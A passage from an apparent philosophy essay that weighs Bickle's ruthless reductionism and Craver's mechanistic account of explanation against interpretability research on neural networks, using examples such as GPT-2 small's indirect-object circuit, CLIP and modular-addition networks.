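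The choice of behaviour is part of the problem. If Jonas and Kording had tested whether the processor could add, copy a number or compare two numbers, the lesions would have been much more informative. But a researcher has to know or guess that a processor is built from such operations before testing for them. Many capability labels resemble the games more than the operations. "Answers science questions" and "solves logic puzzles" describe things that people want from a model, and there is no particular reason why a network should have separate parts for them. Li and Subramani found that tasks as different as addition and science questions share many of their most important components, which is what one would expect if networks don't have separate parts for such tasks.

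Even good evidence of all four kinds may not amount to an explanation. A neurophysiologist has objected that the muscle proteins actin and myosin would pass all four tests as the basis of walking. They interact during walking, blocking their interactions prevents it, triggering those interactions in the right pattern produces it, and much other evidence supports their involvement. Yet they are just as necessary for hopping, so they can't explain why an animal is walking rather than hopping. In a language model, the matrix that turns the final activations into logits is involved in every answer in much the same way.

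Bickle considers a version of this worry. Philosophers distinguish the parts that make up a phenomenon from background conditions that merely affect it, but his account does not. He replies that if reductionist scientists don't use the distinction, philosophers are wrong to demand it. He admits that this answer is unsatisfying, but adds that scientists use many control experiments to separate relevant molecules from irrelevant ones that are equally active. Such controls do exclude many background conditions. The logit matrix would fail a control that tested other tasks, and actin would fail one that tested several movements. But these controls would also exclude a component that several tasks share, even if it does something essential to the task being studied.

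### What the behavioural test measures

Bickle's reductions depend on tests such as freezing and investigation time, so they are only as good as those tests. Abel and colleagues trained mice with inactive PKA to find a platform hidden under the water in a pool, and the mice found it about as quickly as normal mice did. On the 15th day the researchers removed the platform and measured where the mice searched. The altered mice spent much less time than normal mice in the part of the pool where the platform had been. A researcher who measured only how quickly the mice found the platform would have concluded that the pathway had no role in spatial memory.

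Measures of a language model's performance can disagree in the same way. When Xu ablated OLMoE's S-inhibition heads, accuracy and the logit gap disagreed, so whether the heads "produce the capability" depends on which measure is used.

The opposite mistake is to find an effect and mislabel it. Some of the first mice bred without a particular memory-related gene were also jumpy and tried frantically to avoid being touched. If such a mouse does badly in a maze, the cause may be its memory or its jumpiness. Abel and colleagues could address this kind of problem because their second test, fear of the tone, required similar senses and movements but relied on a different part of the brain.

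Evaluators often lack such a test. Suppose researchers find heads in BERT whose ablation reduces its score on sentence entailment from 90% to 50%, and that restoring the heads restores the score. If BERT had been getting its answers by counting shared words, the researchers have found heads that count shared words. Repeating the experiment, or intervening more precisely, would not show that it is wrong to label them entailment heads. The researchers would need examples where one sentence entails another but shares few words with it, or shares many words without entailing it. A good evaluator would have wanted these examples before anyone looked inside the network.

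Ruthless reductionism gives researchers no way to detect this mistake, because it uses whatever test the field accepts. That is fairly safe when researchers have used a test for decades and know its weaknesses. But many AI benchmarks are only a few years old, and researchers still disagree about what they measure. An intervention can't turn a doubtful measure of reasoning into a good one, so a reduction that relies on that measure is doubtful too.

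Ablation can't decide between the two labels for GPT-2 small's circuit either, because both call for the same answers on Wang and colleagues' templates.

### Whether higher levels are only heuristic

Philosophical critics of Bickle have pointed to genetics and the study of language, where scientists have linked lower and higher levels in many ways without reducing or completely explaining the higher one. For example, scientists often discover that a gene affects a trait without learning how it does so or which other genes and conditions it needs. These critics expect the sciences of mind and brain to remain a patchwork of partial explanations at different levels, and see no reason for psychology to become redundant. They also object to metascience, because describing what scientists call an explanation doesn't settle whether it is a good one.

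Metascience can also mislead because it relies on the most celebrated papers. Eric Kandel shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in medicine partly for showing how changes in the connections between neurons underlie learning in the sea slug *Aplysia*, and Bickle has treated this work as a model of successful reduction. Kandel's group concentrated on the connections from sensory neurons to motor neurons. Other researchers estimated that these connections directly account for only 25% to 55% of the reflex they were meant to explain. Much of the rest passes through other neurons that are harder to study. A philosopher who read only the landmark papers might miss this.

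Bickle acknowledges that published papers are a heavily edited record of laboratory work and that conclusions drawn from them can be wrong. But he points out that the scientists who studied CREB wrote of a molecular understanding of memory itself and didn't restrict their claims to neurons or circuits. Their wording is good evidence of how they saw their work but much weaker evidence that circuits have no explanatory role, because a scientist can truthfully report that a protein affects memory while leaving others to explain the steps in between.

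Neural networks test the claim about heuristics fairly directly. If higher-level descriptions were useful only for finding the lower-level mechanism, a researcher who already had the whole mechanism would not need them. Nanda and colleagues had the whole mechanism from the start, since they had every weight of the network that added modulo 113 and could calculate its output for any pair of numbers. But they didn't understand how it worked until they described it as adding angles.

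Bickle could answer that "adding angles" is only a coarser description of the weights, which is true but makes it no less explanatory. He could also say that brains are different because nobody has a complete list of a brain's molecules and connections, so it may be reasonable in neuroscience to treat the discovery of a molecule as the main achievement. In AI the components are known in advance, so most of the work is finding the right way to describe them.

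### A picture without levels

Bickle's position has changed since 2003. In *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*, Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022) still consider the early reductionist experiments very successful, but concede that altering one component at a time can miss other important components. They hope to leave the dispute about reduction behind.

Their example is a study of how mice link memories. Mice explored one cage and then, five hours later, another. Two days later they received a shock in the second cage, and afterwards they froze in both, although they had received no shock in the first. Mice that had explored the cages seven days apart froze only in the second. The researchers found that a receptor called CCR5 normally ends the period in which memories can become linked. When they deleted its gene, mice linked the two cages even when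 they explored them seven days apart. The researchers also recorded more than 300 neurons in each mouse, using tiny microscopes on the animals' heads, and found that the deletion increased the overlap between the groups of neurons active in the two cages.

In this study, researchers could follow a change from a molecule to the excitability of neurons, the overlap between groups of neurons and finally behaviour. Bickle and colleagues think such experiments make it pointless to sort these things into levels. They prefer to picture molecules inside cells, cells inside circuits and circuits inside an animal, all interacting as one system. If someone deleted CCR5 and also artificially prevented the two groups of neurons from overlapping, the mice would presumably fail to link the memories. On the usual picture, a higher-level cause has overridden a lower-level one, which many philosophers find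 puzzling, but the result is not puzzling if both changes are interventions on the same system.

This is a considerable retreat from the claim that circuits are dispensable, because the overlap between groups of neurons is now part of the explanation. It also suits neural networks, where changing a weight changes an attention head's output, which changes the logits and then the text, which becomes input for the next calculation. We can understand this sequence without a theory of how one level acts on another.

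Bickle and colleagues say that neuroscientists would ideally be able to observe and manipulate every kind of component on the relevant timescale and see how each affects the others, but that this is still a long way off. Researchers who study open language models have been able to do this for years, and they still disagree about whether GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. They disagree about which description of the network's behaviour is true, and an evaluator would face the same question without treating attention heads as a higher level than weights, or capabilities as a higher level than heads.

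## Mechanistic explanation as an alternative to reduction

Many philosophers of science would say that researchers who find a circuit have explained a capability without reducing it to anything. On this view, a circuit is a mechanism, and people explain what a system does by describing how its parts work together. Cummins developed an early version of this idea, analyzing capacities into simpler ones. Philosophers of mechanism add that the simpler capacities must belong to real parts of the system, which researchers can identify by experiment.

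### Parts, activities and organization

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, define a mechanism as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organized so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. In their main example, the phenomenon is a roundworm backing away when someone touches its head. The parts include touch-sensitive neurons, motor neurons and muscles, whose activities include signalling and contracting. The way these parts are connected turns a touch at the front into a movement backwards.

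The circuit for completing a repeated sequence fits this definition well. Its parts are a previous-token head and an induction head, and their organization matters because the induction head must be in a later layer. This distinguishes the circuit from an aggregate such as a pile of sand, whose mass stays the same however the grains are arranged. Povich and Craver's *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* gives the example of two toothpicks stacked to form a catapult that launches raisins, which neither toothpick could do alone.

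A mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Craver and colleagues say that there is no mechanism of the worm, only mechanisms for the things it does. Similarly, any circuit in GPT-2 small is a circuit for some task, so a researcher has to describe the behaviour before looking for the parts that produce it. A badly chosen capability label can therefore misdirect the search from the start.

Levels depend on the phenomenon too. One thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component of what the other does. Povich and Craver think it makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses. In 1958, by contrast, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into about six levels, from elementary particles to societies, each with its own theory. Philosophers of mechanism don't need a theory for each level. This makes their approach useful for AI,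 because it is doubtful that capability labels form a theory.

### Changing the part and engaging the whole

A worm has many parts that play no role in its retreat, so researchers need a way to tell which ones belong to the mechanism. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, based on experiments that biologists already do. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism for a whole's behaviour if:

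1. the part is a part of the whole;
2. some change to the part's activity changes the whole's behaviour; and
3. some change to the whole's behaviour changes the part's activity.

Ablation and patching test the second condition. Researchers test the third by having the whole system perform the task and observing the part, as neuroscientists do when they record from a brain region while someone memorizes a list.

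The name mover heads in GPT-2 small are parts of the network. Ablating them hardly reduces the logit gap because later components compensate. But path patching reveals a clear effect, and Craver's condition requires only some change that makes a difference. Povich and Craver also regard mutual manipulability as sufficient but not necessary, since disabling a redundant part may not affect the whole.

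For the third condition, one could replace the second "John" with a new name: "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in this sentence, so the S-inhibition heads should no longer suppress "John". If Wang and colleagues are right, the name movers will divide their attention more evenly between "Mary" and "John" than on the original sentence.

This condition is easier to meet in a network than in a worm, because every attention head produces an output for every token, so almost any change to a sentence slightly alters the activity of almost every head. Comparing head activity on two sentences is therefore informative only if the sentences differ mainly in the feature that defines the task.

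Craver's conditions also suggest that the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. GPT-2 small can't do the task without its later perceptrons, and their activity presumably changes with the sentence as well. The conditions don't by themselves distinguish a part specific to one task from a part that nearly every task needs, so they don't exclude these perceptrons even if removing them would damage many other tasks.

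Some critics think the test is incoherent. Craver took his notion of intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which one finds out whether A affects B by changing A in a way that can alter B only through A. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarizes Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini's objection that a part's activity belongs to the whole's behaviour, so nobody can change one independently of the other. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel defends Craver against the related charge that he used a theory of causation to analyse a relation that isn't causal. A nerve impulse, for example, doesn't cause its own rising phase, because the rising phase is part of the impulse.

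Craver and colleagues instead revised the account, treating the phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output, and a component as something that lies causally between the two. Changing the input and observing the component is then an ordinary causal experiment, and so is changing the component and observing the output. They also require the two experiments to match. This version suits transformers, in which information passes forward through the layers from a definite input (the tokens) to a definite output (the logits). But every layer lies between the tokens and the logits, so researchers still have to find out which components make a difference to the task.

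### Whether this is reduction

In *Beyond reduction* (2005), Craver objects that models of reduction describe formal inferences between theories at different levels, which is not how the fields of neuroscience combine their work. He argues that each field adds constraints on a shared description of a mechanism, which may come from any level. Povich and Craver compare the result to a mosaic rather than a layer cake.

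Research on GPT-2 small illustrates how researchers can use constraints from both a network's behaviour and its internals without deriving either from the other. The network's errors when Mary's name occurs twice are behavioural evidence against any account in which it relies only on grammatical role. Its attention heads that detect repetition are internal evidence for an account based on repetition.

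William Bechtel, another leading philosopher of mechanism, calls mechanistic explanations reductionist because they decompose a system and appeal to its components, but he also thinks higher levels keep some autonomy. Schaffner came to expect mostly patchy, partial reductions in biology, and a description of a mechanism could easily count as one. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* (2018) describes mechanistic explanation as reductionist "only to a moderate extent", because it doesn't replace the whole mechanism with general laws about its constituents.

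Part of this disagreement is about what "reduction" means. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026), which is about the physical traces of memories, distinguishes methodological, explanatory and ontological reduction. Methodological reductionists hold that experiments on lower-level parts can provide valuable information about higher-level phenomena. Anyone who ablates an attention head to learn about a model's capabilities accepts this. Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, defends the stronger principle that fully understanding a system requires decomposing it at lower levels. He argues that such decomposition is possible even when the parts change their function with context, because researchers can often find the components that cause these changes.

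Couch (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism*. He thinks mechanisms support a form of antireductionism, even if we treat mechanistic explanations as arguments, because a whole does more than the sum of its parts. The premise is correct, but few reductionists would deny it. A Nagelian can include the arrangement of the parts among the auxiliary assumptions, and the derivation of modular addition from a circuit depends on how the network's components are connected. Couch's point counts mainly against attempts to explain a whole from a list of its parts alone.

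### Identities between levels

Péter Fazekas and Gergely Kertész think that philosophers of mechanism are committed to more reduction than some of them admit. Fazekas and Kertész (2011), in *Causation at different levels*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A mechanism explains a behaviour only if its organized parts produce that very behaviour. If they produced anything else, researchers would have explained something else.
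2. What the whole does must therefore be identical to what the organized parts do.
3. The whole and its parts are described in different vocabularies, so researchers need bridge principles to make the identity apparent.
4. The whole therefore has no more causal autonomy than it would on a standard account of reduction.

In *Are higher mechanistic levels causally autonomous?*, Fazekas and Kertész add that this doesn't eliminate the whole or deprive it of effects. The whole has exactly the causal powers of its organized parts. They also accept that people may need higher-level descriptions to state some generalizations, especially when a property has several realizers.

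Bechtel offers three replies, which Fazekas and Kertész try to answer. He argues that a mechanism's lower level includes only its own parts, so outside influences must act on the whole mechanism. They respond that if two wholes interact, their parts interact too, so one can extend the lower-level description to include the surroundings. For example, a user's prompt affects a language model by changing the numbers that enter its first layer.

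Bechtel also says that the whole imposes an organization on its parts. Fazekas and Kertész consider the arrangement of the parts a lower-level fact, which researchers discover by studying the parts. Their view seems right for networks, since nobody could describe a circuit's connections without mentioning its components.

Bechtel's remaining reply concerns constraints. His example is the clock that produces daily rhythms inside a cell. Two genes produce proteins, PER and CRY, that suppress the genes, so the level of these proteins rises and falls, peaking in the middle of the night. Light delays the clock at dusk, advances it at dawn and has no effect during the day. Bechtel infers that the state of the whole clock determines how its parts respond. Fazekas and Kertész deny that this state belongs only to the whole. The clock's phase depends on the concentrations of PER and CRY, which a description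 of the parts already includes.

Their argument about causes is fairly convincing, and Craver seems to accept much of it. Povich and Craver say that the behaviour of the whole and the organized activity of all its parts are "two ways of describing one and the same object". They use "level" for the relation between the whole and each individual part, which is clearly not identity.

But these identities may matter less for capability labels than they seem to. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence, the completion is identical to what all the relevant components do together on that occasion. What the 26 heads do alone can't be identical to the completion if they depend on perceptrons outside the circuit. The identity also holds only between particular events, so it doesn't imply that "identifies indirect objects" names the same kind of mechanism in every network, or even that the phrase is a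 good description of what GPT-2 small did.

### The mechanistic view of neural networks

Several philosophers and AI researchers have applied the mechanistic view to neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms. They contrast this approach with using a separate tool for each question, such as one that highlights the words or pixels that most influenced a decision. These tools are useful, but Kästner and Crook think they can't explain how a system works as a whole or predict what it will do in new conditions.

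One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. Highlighting the label as an important part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit.

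Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the circuit through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found that simple edge filters combine into lines and then into curves. They used artificial images to check that the neurons responded to curves regardless of colour or fill, which made it unlikely that the neurons detected only particular curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and the new network responded to images in much the same way. Kästner and Crook call this recomposition. It is useful evidence because it tests whether the explanation includes enough detail to rebuild the behaviour, which Craver's two experiments do not.

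Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner think that intervening on a network's components gives better evidence of how it processes information than benchmark scores or correlations with its activations do.

Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition. They also warn against separating research on mechanisms from research on behaviour. Behavioural experiments can identify what needs explaining and narrow the possible explanations, particularly when researchers look for unusual errors rather than average scores. Evaluators who run such experiments contribute to the search for mechanisms, even if they never look inside a network.

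Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the most exact definition of the field. They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations of neural networks that are:

- **model-level**, meaning that they explain the network's output and not the behaviour of a larger system that contains it;
- **ontic**, meaning that they refer to things that are really there, not just to useful fictions;
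- **causal-mechanistic**, meaning that they trace every step from cause to effect without gaps; and
- **falsifiable**, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong.

They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with explanations that cite general laws, so a Nagelian derivation from laws of training would not by itself count as causal-mechanistic. They also require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer, which is stricter than Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, which compares outputs. For example, a table of sums could fail this standard even if it reproduced every answer of a network that adds.

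The restriction to models creates a problem for explaining capabilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that evaluators typically test whole systems, which may include a prompting strategy, a method for choosing tokens, and tools. If a chatbot solves equations by calling a calculator, an explanation of how the network predicts its next token covers only part of the capability. Philosophers of mechanism could count the calculator as part of the mechanism, but it would then be misleading to say that the network alone has the capability.

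Ayonrinde and Jaburi also disagree with Williams and colleagues about whether there is one correct explanation. They think a network that generalizes contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and argue that this explanation is unique. Uniqueness is hard to reconcile with Méloux and colleagues' finding that different algorithms can match the same small network perfectly, unless the layer-by-layer standard excludes all but one of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are cautious about reduction, however, because researchers know every number in a network and still don't understand it, and because detailed explanations of its parts may not be enough to derive answers to higher-level questions.

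### From a finding to a mechanism

Craver's conditions can establish that a part is relevant but not what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), proposes five principles for getting from individual findings to a mechanism:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present in a network from information that the network uses.
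3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Find out how the roles depend on each other.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the choice made at the start.

A further principle applies to all of these: any conclusion depends partly on how researchers made their measurements.

Research on animals shows why the third and fourth principles matter. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, but finches with permanent damage to the region recover. The immediate effect therefore partly reflects disruption elsewhere in the brain. In mice preparing to move, researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, and normal activity there quickly returned. When they silenced the area in both halves, normal activity did not return before the waiting period ended. Each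 half could apparently restore the other's activity, which an experiment on one half alone would not have revealed.

Hu and colleagues see these principles as a cycle. A researcher might begin with attention heads, find that different heads do the same job in different networks, conclude that the algorithm is better to study, and revise the description of the mechanism accordingly. Researchers may also have to revise the description of the phenomenon, which Bechtel and Robert Richardson call reconstituting it.

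Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary", the indirect object. They found attention heads that detect repeated names, and they found that the model makes more errors when Mary is mentioned a second time. Given these findings, a researcher could redescribe the phenomenon as outputting the name that occurs once. This would also change later experiments, because the most informative test sentences would be those that separate grammatical role from repetition.

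Researchers go back and forth between behaviour and circuits. Nagel's model can't represent this process, because the derivation needs a fixed conclusion. Schaffner's model allows a corrected conclusion, but it mainly describes the relation between finished theories. Philosophers of mechanism can explain why researchers work this way. Redefining the phenomenon can change which parts are relevant, and learning about the parts can lead researchers to redefine the phenomenon. For example, CLIP may have seemed to recognize apples until researchers discovered how much a written label affected its classifications.

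### When to keep, split or drop a label

This flexibility leaves room for bad explanations. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that philosophers of mechanism haven't supplied adequate standards for distinguishing good explanations from clearly bad ones. In her view, their principles about causes, parts and levels all still need to be worked out. Someone could describe parts that really produce a behaviour and still choose unhelpful parts or the wrong amount of detail.

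The same lack of standards affects capability labels. Clock and pizza networks both perform modular addition, apparently by different methods. If researchers distinguish capabilities by their mechanisms, they should split the label, but McCracken and colleagues describe both methods as versions of one algorithm. Craver argued in 2009 that deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and even where one mechanism ends and another begins, unavoidably depends in part on convention. If he is right, researchers can't expect to settle whether to split "addition" just by describing the mechanisms more carefully.

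It is equally unclear when evaluators should drop a capability label. If BERT judges entailment by counting shared words, one evaluator might say that it lacks the capability, and another that it has an unreliable version of it. The two could agree on the mechanism's parts, activities and organization, and on which sentences will cause errors. They disagree about how much a model must get right to count as judging entailment, and experiments on BERT's components cannot resolve that disagreement.

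Philosophers of mechanism could reply that they never promised a rule for revising categories. They wanted to describe how scientists explain things, and scientists often revise their categories without such a rule. But evaluators have to decide which capability labels to use on a leaderboard, possibly before anyone has found the mechanism. They could state in advance which errors a model may make and still keep a label, then use what researchers learn about its mechanism to look for errors that would disqualify it.
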